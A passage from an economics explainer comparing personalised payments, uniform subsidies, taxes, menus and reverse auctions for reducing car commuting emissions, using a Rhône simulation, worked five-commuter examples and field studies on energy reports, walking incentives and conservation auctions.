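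| Policy | Public spending (€ a day) | Commuters' losses (€ a day) | Sum (€ a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised payments | 1,799 | 0 | 1,799 |
| Orders | 0 | 1,799 | 1,799 |
| Uniform subsidy (Tripod) | 3,597 | −1,798 | 1,799 |
| Uniform tax | −116,167 | 117,966 | 1,799 |

### Checking the tax figures

This table gives the corrected figure for the commuters' loss under the tax, €117,966. The November 2023 manuscript by Javaudin and colleagues prints €114,368.89 because it subtracts the switching costs from the revenue instead of adding them. Its rows for payments, orders and the subsidy add up.

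The revenue figure, however, is consistent with the study's other numbers. The subsidy pays €3,596.97 for 17.878 tonnes, or about €201 per tonne, and the tax uses the same rate. After the switches, commuters still emit 577.4 tonnes a day, which at €201.20 per tonne gives about €116,170, almost exactly the printed revenue. The error is therefore only in the commuters' loss, and because it is 3% of the total, it changes none of the study's conclusions. The article has since appeared in a journal as *Personalised incentives with constrained regulator's budget* (2025), and anyone citing the commuters' loss from that version should check that it exceeds the revenue.

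The tax revenue is about 65 times the cost of the personalised payments, mainly because the tax applies to every tonne commuters still emit, while the payments apply only to the tonnes they avoid. The tax averages about 61 cents a day for those who pay it.

### Why the subsidy costs twice as much

The planner pays the subsidy at the same rate for every tonne, so the rate must cover the most expensive tonne it wants to avoid, about €201. Personalised payments average only €101 per tonne because most switches cost less than the most expensive one.

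The average is half the maximum because the cost of avoiding one more tonne rises almost in a straight line from zero. On a graph, the subsidy's cost is a rectangle €201 high and 17.9 tonnes wide, while the personalised payments fill only the triangle under the line, which is half of the rectangle. The model should produce a roughly straight line because the random part of people's preferences varies on a scale of about €5, while most of the payments are below €1. Within that narrow range, people's switching costs are spread fairly evenly, so about as many commuters need 10 cents as need 50.

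The factor of two is therefore specific to this case. For the five commuters, a subsidy of €3 costs one and a half times as much as personalised payments. If A and B had switching costs of 10 cents each, personalised payments to A, B and C would cost €3.20, while the subsidy would still cost €9. Overpayment is largest when many people would switch for almost nothing but the planner also wants a few reluctant people to switch.

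The comparison also holds choices fixed and lets spending differ. If both policies instead spend €1,800 a day, and the straight line is a fair approximation, a uniform subsidy could offer about €142 per tonne and would avoid about 12.6 tonnes, compared with 17.9 for personalised payments. Full knowledge of preferences would therefore increase the tonnes avoided by about 40%.

### How much to spend

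In the knapsack problem, the planner takes the budget as given and spends all of it if possible. That is sensible only if the budget is the right size. Suppose the planner has €12 a day for the five commuters, which is what the €4 subsidy costs. With personalised payments, the planner could get A, B, C and D to switch, since their switching costs add up to exactly €12. This avoids €16 of harm, compared with €12 under the subsidy, so it is better by the planner's measure. But D's switch costs €6 and avoids only €4 of harm, so society would be better off if the planner kept the last €6.

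The Rhône study has the same problem on a larger scale. Javaudin and colleagues value a tonne of carbon dioxide at €100, based on a French forecast of the carbon price in 2030, and consider two ways to set the budget. The planner can keep spending until the average cost reaches €100 per tonne, which takes about €1,800 a day, or stop when the last tonne costs €100, which takes about €500 a day. They regard both as reasonable and see the choice between them as political.

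If the aim is for people to switch only when the carbon dioxide avoided is worth more than the switch costs, the correct budget is the lower one, about €500 a day. At €1,800 a day, the payments cost €1,799 and avoid carbon dioxide worth €1,788, so the losses on the expensive switches cancel out the gains on the cheap ones. On the straight-line approximation, the lower budget would avoid about 9 tonnes, roughly half as much, and leave a net gain of more than €400 a day. The matching tax would be €100 per tonne instead of €201 and would raise about half as much revenue.

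The higher budget could still be justified if a tonne of carbon dioxide does more than €100 of harm, or if the planner also counts congestion, accidents and local pollution. The external cost of €0.11 per kilometre assumed for the five commuters equals about €570 per tonne of carbon dioxide from a car. A planner who used that figure would want to go well beyond €201, but many more people would then change how they travel, which would start to affect traffic for everyone else.

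### What the knowledge is worth

When the planner knows every commuter's preferences, personalised payments and the matching tax differ only in transfers. The planner compensates the 3,486 people who switch if it uses payments, whereas with the tax it compensates nobody and collects money from 86% of commuters.

These transfers affect the total gain only if raising public money is costly. At William Vickrey's old estimate of an extra 30 cents per dollar raised, the personalised payments would cost society another €540 a day and the subsidy another €1,080. The tax would save nearly €35,000 by replacing other taxes, about twenty times the total switching cost. That figure is probably too favourable to the tax, since a charge on travelling to work also discourages work, and the 30-cent estimate is uncertain. But even if raising a euro cost society only one extra cent, the tax would have an advantage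 of well over €1,000 a day. The case for personalised payments therefore has to be that they spare people the tax, since they do not produce a larger total gain.

Knowing people's preferences saves the planner the overpayment of a uniform subsidy, which in the Rhône is about €1,798 a day, or 52 cents for each person who switches. To find those people, however, the planner has to know the preferences of all 221,571 commuters. Spread over all of them, the saving is less than one cent per person per day, or about €1.60 in a year of 200 working days. Unless the planner can learn a commuter's switching cost for less than that, it would do better to pay the uniform subsidy. *Large-Scale Allocation of Personalized Incentives* acknowledges that precise information about preferences is hard to collect and that personalised payments are still a long way from practical use.

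## What happens when the planner must guess

A planner who cannot observe each person's switching cost can guess it and offer that amount. If the guess is too low, the person refuses, and a worthwhile switch may not happen. If the guess is too high, the person accepts, and the planner overpays by the difference.

Suppose the planner guesses a switching cost of €2 for A, €1 for B, €4 for C, €5 for D and €3 for E. It offers each person that amount, unless it exceeds the €4 of harm a drive causes.

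| Commuter | True switching cost (€) | Offer (€) | Response | Loss from the wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | Accepts | Overpayment of €1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | Refuses | Net gain of €2 forgone |
| C | 3 | 4 | Accepts | Overpayment of €1 |
| D | 6 | None | Drives | None |
| E | 10 | 3 | Refuses | None |

Only A and C switch, and the planner pays them €6. With full knowledge, the same €6 would have moved A, B and C.

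The planner's worst guess is €7 too low for E, but it does no damage because E refuses the €3 and keeps driving, which is the right outcome. As long as no offer exceeds the harm, nobody whose switching cost exceeds the harm will accept one. Orders lack this protection. If the planner used the same guesses to order people out of their cars, it would send A, B, C and E to the bus, at a cost of €16 to avoid €16 of harm. Javaudin and colleagues consider orders well suited to imperfect information because people then always do what the planner wants, but a planner with poor information may order the wrong people to switch.

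Overpaying one person by €1 does not make up for offering another €1 too little. Javaudin and colleagues worry less about errors in estimating individual emissions, because an overestimate for one person can offset an underestimate for another in the total.

The two errors also differ in size. At the old estimate of 30 cents of extra loss per euro of public money, overpaying A by €1 costs society 30 cents, because the euro is only transferred to A. Losing B's switch costs society €1.40, which is the €2 net gain minus the 60-cent loss from raising the money for B's payment. So the planner should add something to its guesses. If it adds €1 to each offer, up to a maximum of €4, A, B and C all switch for a total of €9, and the net gain rises from €2.20 to €3.30. How much to add depends on how many people would have accepted the lower offer.

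### The best single offer

The question is easiest to answer for people who look alike to the planner, so that it has to offer all of them the same sum p. Let h be the harm that each switch avoids, and λ the cost of public funds per euro raised. The planner does not know any individual's switching cost s, but it knows how costs are distributed. F(p) is the share of people whose cost is at most p, and the density f(p) measures how many have costs very close to p. The expected net gain per person is

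hF(p) − ∫₀ᵖ s f(s) ds − λpF(p)

The terms are the harm avoided, the switching costs of those who accept, and the extra loss from raising the money to pay them.

Now suppose the planner raises the offer slightly. For each euro of increase, f(p) more people accept, and each of these switches brings a gain of h − p. Public spending rises by p for each newcomer, but also by one euro for each of the F(p) people who would have accepted anyway. At the best offer, the gain just equals the extra loss:

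(h − p) f(p) = λ[p f(p) + F(p)]

Dividing by f(p) gives

h − p = λ(p + F(p)/f(p))

The ratio F(p)/f(p) is the additional overpayment to existing recipients for each newcomer. Among the five commuters, raising the offer from €2 to €3 persuades C to switch, which yields a gain of €1. The planner must pay €5 more, because C receives €3 and A and B each receive an extra €1. At 30 cents per euro, raising that money costs society €1.50, which exceeds the gain, so it is better to keep the offer at €2 and let C continue to drive.

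If switching costs range evenly upwards from zero, F(p)/f(p) equals p, and the best offer is

p = h/(1 + 2λ)

A planner who knew everyone's cost s would instead pay each person exactly s whenever h − s is at least λs, which means whenever s is at most h/(1 + λ). With h = €4 and λ = 0.3, that cut-off is €3.08, while the best single offer is €2.50. People with costs between €2.50 and €3.08 keep driving only because the planner cannot tell them apart from people who would switch for less.

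The loss from not knowing individual costs is moderate in this case. Substituting the two results into the expression for the net gain shows that the single offer achieves (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ) of the gain from payments based on known costs, or about 81% when λ is 0.3. The fraction never falls below one half, however expensive public money becomes.

For the five commuters, the best single offer is €2.

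| Policy | Who takes the bus | Public spending (€) | Net gain if λ = 0 (€) | Net gain if λ = 0.3 (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments equal to known costs | A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 4.20 |
| Guessed payments | A, C | 6 | 4 | 2.20 |
| Single offer of €2 | A, B | 4 | 5 | 3.80 |
| Single offer of €3 | A, B, C | 9 | 6 | 3.30 |
| Single offer of €4 | A, B, C | 12 | 6 | 2.40 |
| Uniform tax of €4 | A, B, C | −8 | 6 | 8.40 |

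At λ = 0.3, the guessed payments do worse than any of the single offers, including the crude subsidy of €4, so a planner whose guesses are this poor would do better to ignore those guesses. The tax still has the largest gain because its revenue replaces other taxes.

If public money had no extra cost, the best single offer would equal the harm. The planner would need no information about switching costs, and overpayment would be a harmless transfer. Not knowing these costs is a problem only because payments require taxes elsewhere, or because the budget is fixed and a euro of overpayment cannot be used to persuade someone else to switch.

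Economists who study regulation reached the same trade-off decades ago. David Baron and Roger Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, considered a regulator who sets a firm's price and subsidy when only the firm knows its costs. Their regulator gives less weight to the firm's profit than to consumers' gains. It does best by treating the firm's cost as higher than it is, by a multiple of F/f. The firm then produces less than it would if the regulator knew its cost, but the regulator pays less information rent. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, let the regulator see the firm's total cost but not how much effort the firm put into reducing it. They included the cost of public funds explicitly, and it enters their solution as λ/(1 + λ). The condition for the commuters takes the same form when both sides are divided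 by 1 + λ:

h/(1 + λ) = p + [λ/(1 + λ)] × F(p)/f(p)

In all three cases, the planner gives up some worthwhile activity to avoid overpaying everyone who would have accepted less. Menus and auctions can reduce this loss in some settings by getting people to reveal their costs.

### Guessing around Lyon

Javaudin and colleagues tested payments based on guesses by hiding the random part of their simulated Rhône commuters' preferences from the planner. The planner knew only how each commuter currently travelled and the part of their preferences that the model predicts from their traits and journey.

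The planner offers each person the average switching cost among people who have the same predicted values and prefer their current means of transport. It makes the offers one at a time, starting with those that have the largest expected carbon saving per euro. It pays nothing for a refused offer and continues until it has spent its budget of €1,800 a day.

| | Preferences known | Random part hidden |
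|---|---|---|
| Offers made | 3,486 | 419 |
| Offers accepted | 3,486 | 247 |
| Money spent (€ a day) | 1,799 | 1,797 |
| Average accepted payment (€) | 0.52 | 7.28 |
| Carbon dioxide saved (tonnes a day) | 17.9 | 3.8 |
| Cost per tonne (€) | 101 | 473 |

When the planner must guess, the same budget saves about a fifth as much carbon dioxide as under full knowledge. The main reason is the size of the offers, which averaged 14 times as much per switch. Javaudin and colleagues attribute the smaller saving partly to refusals, since commuters turned down 41% of the offers, but refusals alone cannot explain it because the money from a refused offer remains available for the next person.

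### Why the offers were so large

The size follows from the formula for the offers. Let d be the predictable part of a person's switching cost, which is the predicted value of the default choice minus that of the alternative. It is negative if the person's traits suggest that they should prefer the bus. Let μ be the scale of the random part, which Javaudin and colleagues put at €4.88. The offer is then

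offer = μ × [1 + exp(−d/μ)] × ln[1 + exp(d/μ)]

The same model gives the chance that the person accepts.

| Predictable part of switching cost, d (€) | Offer (€) | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 4.92 | 63% |
| −5 | 5.67 | 62% |
| 0 | 6.77 | 60% |
| 5 | 8.83 | 57% |
| 20 | 20.41 | 51% |

The offer never falls below €4.88, however low d is. If a driver's age, occupation and journey all suggest she would take the bus, but she drives anyway, she must have a strong reason that the planner cannot see, such as a child to drop off on the way. In this model, that unseen reason outweighs the known advantages of the bus by at least €4.88 on average, however large those advantages are.

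When the random part of people's preferences is hidden, the planner cannot pick out the nearly indifferent people it paid under full knowledge. It instead offers each of them the average for everybody who looks similar.

The rule also implies that between 50% and 63% of people accept, whatever their traits and whatever the value of μ. The 59% in the simulation falls within this range. A planner with much better data who followed the same rule would make smaller offers, but people would still refuse between 37% and 50% of them. The acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the planner knows the commuters.

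About half of the money was probably overpayment. According to the model, people who accept an offer of €7.28 under this rule have an average switching cost of about €3.40. On that basis, the 247 people who switched bore a total cost of roughly €850 a day, or more than €220 per tonne saved. So the planner also chose people for whom switching was expensive.

At the €100 per tonne that Javaudin and colleagues use elsewhere, the 3.8 tonnes are worth only €380. The switches therefore cost more than they were worth, even before counting the cost of public funds. Capping each offer at the value of the harm would have prevented this, but would also have ruled out nearly every offer. At €100 per tonne, an offer of €4.88 is worth making only if it saves at least 49 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which is what a car emits over about 250 kilometres.

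### Many small offers

The uniform subsidy uses less information than the guessed payments but costs less than half as much per tonne, at about €201. With a budget of €1,800, it would save 12.6 tonnes on the earlier straight-line approximation, more than three times what the guessed payments save.

The subsidy works because the planner pays nothing to people who refuse it. The planner can therefore offer a small sum to everyone whose switch would save carbon, without first identifying who would accept. Those who do accept are mostly nearly indifferent people, whom the planner could not find by guessing, and they receive about €1 each.

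The formula for the best single offer shows that the planner could hardly improve on this with the traits in the model. Within every group of drivers, the model spreads switching costs almost evenly from zero upwards, for sums well below €4.88. Age or occupation may double the number who would switch for 50 cents, but it also doubles the number who would switch for 25 cents. The ratio F(p)/f(p) therefore stays close to p in every group, so the best offer is a uniform subsidy, set at the same fraction of the harm for everyone. The argument also holds for a fixed budget.

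Javaudin and colleagues present their guessing rule as a heuristic, not as the best policy. They expect the best policy to be a compromise between offers that are too large and too small, and *Large-Scale Allocation of Personalized Incentives* leaves finding it to future work. The fall from 17.9 tonnes to 3.8 therefore does not measure the effect of missing information alone. If the approximation is right, a planner who lacks that information but makes small offers to everyone loses about 30% of the saving, while the guessing rule loses 79%.

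Javaudin and colleagues also state that the tax remains efficient under imperfect information because the right tax rate hardly changes, but they report no test of this. This is plausible for errors about individuals, which average out, but less plausible for errors that affect everyone. If all switching costs were twice as high as the model assumes, a tax of €201 per tonne would save only about 9 tonnes, though it would still do so at the lowest possible switching cost.

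### When observable traits help

A planner can often see something related to switching costs, such as where people live. *Can price discrimination incentivize behavior change* (Dizon-Ross and Zucker, 2022) calls using such information "tagging on observables". It is also known as third-degree price discrimination, the practice behind student and pensioner discounts.

Suppose A and B live next to a bus stop and the other three commuters do not. The planner can offer €2 to people near the stop and €3 to the rest. A, B and C then switch for €7 in total, compared with €9 under a single offer of €3 and €6 under full knowledge. Using this one visible trait removes two thirds of the overpayment. With λ at 0.3, the net gain is €3.90, only 10 cents more than under the best single offer, because C's switch adds little once the planner has paid for it.

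Not every informative trait justifies a different offer. Suppose one group's switching costs range evenly from zero to €10 and another's from zero to €20. People in the first group are twice as likely to accept any given offer, but the best offer to both is €2.50. A trait changes the offer if it shows where costs begin. For a group whose costs range evenly upwards from a, the best offer is

p = (h + λa)/(1 + 2λ)

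If a is €2, the offer rises to about €2.88. The planner can pay this group more because nobody in it would have switched for less than €2, so it overpays fewer people. If costs begin above €3.08, the planner should make no offer.

Knowing who is likely to respond is more valuable when including a person costs money whether or not they respond. Letters, meters and home visits have this cost, while an offer on a phone app has almost none. Several field studies of targeting cover programmes with a cost per household, so the gains they report may overstate the benefit of using people's traits to personalise a simple payment for switching.

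### Measured gains from targeting

The largest of these studies, Knittel and Stolper's *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment* (2025), analysed 15 rounds of an experiment with 902,581 customers of Eversource, a power company in New England. Most households in the programme received regular reports by post that compared their electricity use with that of similar neighbours and suggested ways to save. The reports reduced consumption by an average of 9 kilowatt-hours a month, or 1%, but the predicted effect ranged from about 1 to 33 kilowatt-hours. Households that used more electricity tended to cut back more.

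In the accepted manuscript, Knittel and Stolper (2024), a year of reports costs $7 per household, and each kilowatt-hour saved is worth 6.5 cents to society. A household that places no value on the reports must save about 9 kilowatt-hours a month to cover that cost, and the average household roughly breaks even. Most of the gain therefore comes from choosing the right households, as it did with the five commuters.

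Knittel and Stolper chose them with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides households by their traits and estimates the programme's effect in each group. They trained it on half of a sample and tested it on the other half, a group of 123,698 households. The actual programme sent reports to 102,853 of these and produced an estimated net benefit of $0.58 a year per household in the test group. Sending reports only to the 66,256 households selected using the forest would have raised that estimate to $2.79, or 4.8 times as much.

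Sending reports to 36,597 fewer households saves about $256,000 a year, which is nearly all of this gain of about $273,000. Targeting removed over a third of the mailings and kept the programme's benefits almost unchanged. There is no such saving with a payment that people can refuse for free.

The forest did less well when it had to predict the response of households that joined later and differed from those it had learned from, producing 2.95 times the net benefit of the actual programme. A real planner is usually in this position, since it has to choose future participants based on past ones. A simpler rule, based only on past electricity consumption, came within about 10% of the forest in both tests, and the difference was not statistically significant.

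*Choosing Who Chooses* (Ida, Ishihara and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in Japan that tested a rebate of 100 yen, about one dollar, for each kilowatt-hour that households saved at peak times. According to Ito's *Leveraging Self-selection and Machine-learning Methods to Achieve Optimal Policy Assignment*, the researchers randomly divided 3,870 households into three groups. They enrolled one group automatically, excluded another and let the third choose. Running the programme costs about 291 yen per participating household per season, so enrolling households that barely respond wastes money.

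Enrolling everyone produced an estimated net gain of 120.7 yen per household per season, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Ida and colleagues then looked for the best way to assign households using income, the number of people at home on weekdays, confidence in their ability to save energy, and two measures of past electricity use. In the 2023 revision, they estimated that enrolling only the right 52% of households would raise the gain to 387.8 yen.

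The 2023 estimate was too high. When researchers search through many possible rules, the one that looks best in their data does so partly by luck, so judging it on the same data overstates its gain. The estimate already included a correction for this, but a stricter one later cut the gain to 186.4 yen. This is still 54% more than the gain from enrolling everyone, though only slightly more than the 180.6 yen from letting all households choose. Using traits to decide which households should have a choice raised the gain to 477 yen.

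The most efficient rule may also favour people who are well off. In the version Ito describes, it paid larger rebates, on average, to households with higher incomes. The researchers could reduce this effect by giving more weight to poorer households, but the total gain would be smaller.

Planners can also use much coarser categories. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) simulates 27 combinations of rebates for urban, suburban and rural households. With a budget of $42 million, the combination that leads to the most installations gives urban households the highest rebate and rural households the lowest. A planner whose only aim is to maximise installations would choose this combination, but a rural household may well object to receiving less for the same solar panels.

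The closest field evidence on personalised payments comes from health policy. Dizon-Ross and Zucker (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy*, paid people to exercise in an experiment with 6,800 adults in urban India who had diabetes or high blood pressure. Letting participants choose from a menu of payment schemes increased the payments' effect on exercise by 80% compared with a single scheme for everyone, without raising the programme's cost. Basing each person's payments on an extensive set of observable traits worked about as well, but it requires far more data, and people who know which traits lead to a better offer have a reason to misreport them.

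## Menus and auctions that reveal preferences

The planner could ask each commuter to state a switching cost and promise to pay that amount, up to the €4 of harm, to anyone who takes the bus. A would switch for €1 but gains €3 by answering "€4", and B and C also do best by answering "€4". D and E would lose by switching for €4, so they keep driving. The planner pays €12 for three switches, the same as under a uniform subsidy of €4.

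Asking people about their preferences fails because their answers set their payments, so they can gain by misreporting them. The planner needs an incentive-compatible scheme, in which each person does best by telling the truth or by picking the option designed for someone like them. In the case of payments to landowners for conservation, Ferraro (2005) names menus of contracts, auctions and the use of visible traits as ways to reduce overpayment.

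### When the choice is yes or no

A menu is a list of options from which each person picks one. If people can only take the bus or drive, the options for taking the bus differ only in their payment. Everyone who takes the bus picks the highest payment, so the menu amounts to a single offer.

The planner can also vary the probability of an offer. Suppose commuters choose between a guaranteed €2.50 for taking the bus and a lottery with a 50% chance of a €3 offer. C needs €3, so C picks the lottery. A would gain €1 on average from the lottery but €1.50 from the guaranteed payment, so A takes the payment. B gains 50 cents on average either way, and we assume B takes the payment too. On average the planner spends €6.50, and the net gain is €3.55 if raising a euro costs society an extra 30 cents.

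The menu's gain of €3.55 is halfway between the gains from a single offer of €2 (€3.80) and a single offer of €3 (€3.30). Tossing a coin to choose between those two offers would do as well as the menu, and simply offering €2 would do better. If people care only about their average gain, every menu of this kind is equivalent to a random draw among single offers. A random draw helps only a planner whose fixed budget covers the cheaper offer but not the more expensive one.

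### A menu for two commuters

A menu can do more when people choose an amount, such as a number of days, steps or kilowatt-hours. Suppose A and C can each take the bus on up to five days a week, and each extra day is harder than the last. A's first day costs nothing, and each further day costs 50 cents more than the one before. C's first day costs €1, and each further day costs €1 more than the one before. Over all five days, A's cost still averages €1 a day and C's still averages €3.

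| Days on the bus | Total cost to A (€) | Total cost to C (€) | Difference (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 6 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

If each euro spent causes 30 cents of extra loss, a day is worth buying when it costs the commuter at most €3.08. A planner who knew both people's costs would therefore pay €5 to A for five days and €6 to C for three days.

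If the planner offers these two contracts as a menu, A takes C's. Three days cost A only €1.50, so A gains €4.50 from C's contract and nothing from the one meant for A. To get A to take the bus on five days, the planner has to pay €9.50, which leaves A the same €4.50 gain. In general, A's overpayment equals the difference between what C's contract costs C and what it would cost A, shown in the last column of the table.

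The planner can reduce A's overpayment from €4.50 to €2.50 by cutting C's contract from three days to two. C's third day would bring a gain of €1, but it would require €5 more public money (€3 for C and €2 for A), and raising that money would cost society €1.50. The best menu is therefore five days for €7.50 or two days for €3. C will not choose the five days because they would cost C €15.

| Policy | A | C | Overpayment (€) | Net gain (€ a week) |
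|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs known | 5 days for €5 | 3 days for €6 | 0 | 17.70 |
| Menu with three days for C | 5 days for €9.50 | 3 days for €6 | 4.50 | 16.35 |
| Best menu | 5 days for €7.50 | 2 days for €3 | 2.50 | 16.85 |
| Best single rate, €2 a day | 5 days for €10 | 2 days for €4 | 6 | 15.80 |

The best menu closes just over half of the gap between the best single rate and full knowledge. A tax of €4 per drive would still produce a larger net gain, €22.20, because the planner would collect money instead of having to raise it.

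To design the menu, the planner needs to know both cost schedules and how many people have each, but not which person has which schedule. If there were more than six people like C for every person like A, C's third day would be worth buying. If there were four people like A for every person like C, the planner should offer C only one day.

The menu also depends on each day being harder than the last. If every day cost A €1 and C €3, adding a day would be like raising the odds in the lottery, and the best menu would again be a single offer.

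### Paying people to walk

Dizon-Ross and Zucker tested a menu of this kind in a walking experiment in Coimbatore, a city in southern India. People who already walk a lot are the low-cost type, because a high target takes them little extra effort. The researchers gave everyone a pedometer and measured their steps for six days. For the next four weeks, they encouraged participants to meet a daily target and paid all but the monitoring group for each day they met it. The main groups were as follows.

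| Group | Daily target | Payment per successful day (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 10,000, 12,000 or 14,000 steps, assigned at random | None |
| Fixed | 10,000, 12,000 or 14,000 steps, assigned at random | 20 |
| Choice | 10,000, 12,000 or 14,000 steps, as the participant prefers | 16, 18 or 20 |
| Tag | One of the same targets, based on steps in the first six days | 20 |
| Flat choice | Any of the same targets, as the participant prefers | 20 |

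Twenty rupees were worth about 33 US cents. The choice menu pays less for the lower targets to discourage good walkers from choosing them. Dizon-Ross and Zucker did not know participants' cost schedules, so they based the menu on data from an earlier trial and a small pilot.

In Dizon-Ross and Zucker's updated 2025 figures, the monitoring group walked 7,192 steps a day, the group with a fixed target of 12,000 walked 7,720, and the choice group walked 8,140. The fixed target thus added 528 steps and the menu added another 420, which is the 80% improvement. Payments averaged 5.90 rupees a day with the fixed target and 6.30 with the menu, a difference that could be due to chance. The planner paid about 11 rupees per thousand extra steps with the fixed target and less than 7 with the menu.

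People sorted themselves much as the theory predicts. About 80% of the fifth who had walked least chose the lowest target, compared with 20% of the fifth who had walked most. The improvement came partly from matching people to targets, not just from the mix of targets. When Dizon-Ross and Zucker reweighted the fixed groups to have the same mix, the choice group still walked 343 more steps, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

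The figure of 80% is imprecise, because both the effect of the fixed target and the improvement on it are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses in the 2023 version give improvements of 60% to 106%. The claim that the menu cost no more depends on comparing it with the 12,000-step target. A single target of 14,000 steps cost significantly less than the menu, and the menu's lead of about 240 steps over it could be due to chance. But the 14,000-step target did little for people who walked least, so a planner who cares most about them has a stronger reason to offer the menu.

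Personalising targets by traits worked only with the right data. The tag group walked 463 steps more than the group with the 12,000-step target, about as much as the choice group. But when Dizon-Ross and Zucker simulated targets based on what a health authority would normally know, such as age, sex and weight, the results were almost the same as with a single target. Past steps were the most useful information, but people can change them.

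Some participants wanted a demanding target for its own sake. On the flat menu, a higher target meant more work for the same money, yet 33% of people chose one, and 90% correctly answered two questions that tested whether they understood this. They may have wanted to commit themselves to walking more, or have taken pride in a higher target. The tag group could get an easy target by walking less in the first six days, but if anything they walked more. Dizon-Ross and Zucker concluded in their 2022 version that the wish for commitment was crucial to the menu's success.

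The 2023 version puts more weight on the difference in payments. In that version, people with the flat menu walked only 98 steps more than those with the fixed target, while the choice group walked 414 more. The gap between the two menus is large but not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show how much each motive contributed. This matters for other uses of menus because many people with diabetes want to exercise more, but fewer drivers may want to be held to taking the bus.

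### Reverse auctions

In a reverse auction, people bid the payment they would accept, and the planner takes the lowest bids. The planner can then pay every winner the same sum or pay each winner their own bid.

Suppose the planner wants two of the five commuters to switch and pays both winners the lowest rejected bid. If everyone bids their true cost, A and B win, and each receives €3, which is C's bid. A has no reason to bid anything other than €1, because A's bid affects whether A wins but not the size of the payment. A higher bid could lose A a profitable payment, and a lower one could win a payment that doesn't cover A's cost. The auction is therefore incentive-compatible, but the planner pays €3 more than the winners' combined costs.

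With three places, the lowest rejected bid is D's €6, and the planner would pay €18 to avoid €12 of harm. The planner can prevent this by setting a reserve price of €4, the most it will pay anyone, but then the auction costs the same as the uniform subsidy. In a city with thousands of bidders, the lowest rejected bid is only slightly above the highest accepted one. The auction then finds the lowest single price that produces the desired number of switches, even if the planner knows nothing about costs beforehand.

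Paying each winner their own bid looks like a way to make personalised payments, but it gives people a reason to bid above their cost. Suppose each commuter thinks that the highest successful bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and €4. Someone with a switching cost of s who bids b gains b − s with a probability of (4 − b)/4, so the best bid is

b = (s + 4)/2

A bids €2.50, B €3 and C €3.50. If the planner accepts all three, it pays €9, although their costs total only €6. In the standard model, where bidders have similar prospects and do not mind risk, the two payment rules cost the planner the same on average. Stoneham, Chaudhri and colleagues (2003) note in *Auctions for conservation contracts* that people who dislike risk bid lower when they receive their own bid, which could favour that rule for farmers with uncertain incomes.

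### What conservation auctions save

Most evidence on such auctions comes from farmland. Stoneham and colleagues describe BushTender, a pilot in two regions of Victoria, Australia, in which the government asked landholders what payment they would accept to protect native vegetation. Landholders knew what the work would cost them, and government experts knew which habitats mattered most. Bidding was sealed and limited to one round, which made collusion harder, and the government paid each winner the amount they bid. The auction offered "large cost savings" compared with a hypothetical scheme that paid a fixed price.

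Treating bids as true costs can overstate such savings. A fixed price of €3 would have attracted all three commuters for €9, the same as the auction, so the auction saves nothing. An evaluator who takes the bids as true costs would conclude that the fixed price has to be €3.50, for a total of €10.50, and that the auction saves 14%.

White and Burton studied two rounds of the Auction for Landscape Recovery in Western Australia. They found that the auction was significantly cheaper than a fixed price if each bid equalled the landholder's cost, but that a fixed price could be cheaper if the bids included some overpayment. The estimated saving also depends on what the auction is compared with. One conservation auction appeared to save 80% compared with a programme that did not select projects for value, 56% compared with the negotiated payments it replaced, and nothing compared with a hypothetical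 programme of careful negotiation. Auctions also usually cost more to run than fixed-price schemes, and the savings have to cover this extra cost.

### Paying for unchanged behaviour

A low bid can mean that a person would have done the same thing without the payment. Suppose a sixth commuter, F, already takes the bus, but the planner cannot verify this. F's switching cost is zero. In the auction with two places, F and A win, and each receives €2, the amount B bid. The planner spends €4 but avoids only one drive, A's.

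The largest auction of this kind is the Conservation Reserve Program in the United States, which pays landowners $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion a year to stop farming cropland for ten years at a time. *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets* (Aspelund and Russo, 2024) uses satellite images to compare the land of owners who just won a contract with that of owners who just missed one. Winning reduced farming by only a quarter of the area under contract, because three out of four landowners at the margin would have left the land unfarmed anyway.

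Among landowners whose bids failed, those who had bid least were the least likely to farm the land afterwards. This makes sense because owners lose little by giving up a field that is barely worth planting. The auction therefore favours some of the landowners whose behaviour it changes least. Aspelund and Russo estimate that each auction is still worth $126 million to society, only 15% of what an ideal choice of contracts would achieve.

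Getting people to reveal their costs does not solve this problem. In simulations by Aspelund and Russo, an auction that makes truthful bidding optimal does worse than the existing one if it still treats all contracted land as land that would otherwise be farmed. Adjusting the scores for how likely each owner is to farm without a contract, using information such as soil quality and the type of contract, works better. This would add $284 million per auction and close 41% of the gap to the ideal.

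A uniform subsidy has the same weakness on a larger scale. According to Aspelund and Russo, paying for all conserved farmland in the country would cost more than forty times the programme's budget. To tax driving, the planner only needs to know who drives, not what people would have done otherwise.

Payments for small changes in behaviour can also reward people for what they would have done anyway. In the earlier trial on which Dizon-Ross and Zucker based their menu, more than half of the money rewarded walking that would have happened without it. California paid households that cut their electricity use. E&E News' *Calif. program subsidized more efficient energy use for both rich and poor* reports that each kilowatt-hour saved cost 94.5 cents on the coast and 2.5 cents inland. Some coastal households may have earned the rebate by accident, for example because they were on holiday that year.

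### Letting households choose whether to join

The Japanese energy experiment by Ida and colleagues tested the simplest form of self-selection, a choice between joining a programme and staying out. Only 37% of the 807 households that had a choice joined, although they could not lose money by joining. The others may therefore have stayed out as much from inertia as because they found it hard to save electricity.

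Households' choices still carried some information. Letting everyone choose gained about 60 yen more per household than enrolling everyone, though this difference is not statistically significant. Dividing the differences between the groups by the shares of households that joined and stayed out gives an average gain of about 486 yen per household that joined, and an average loss of about 95 yen per household that stayed out if it had been enrolled.

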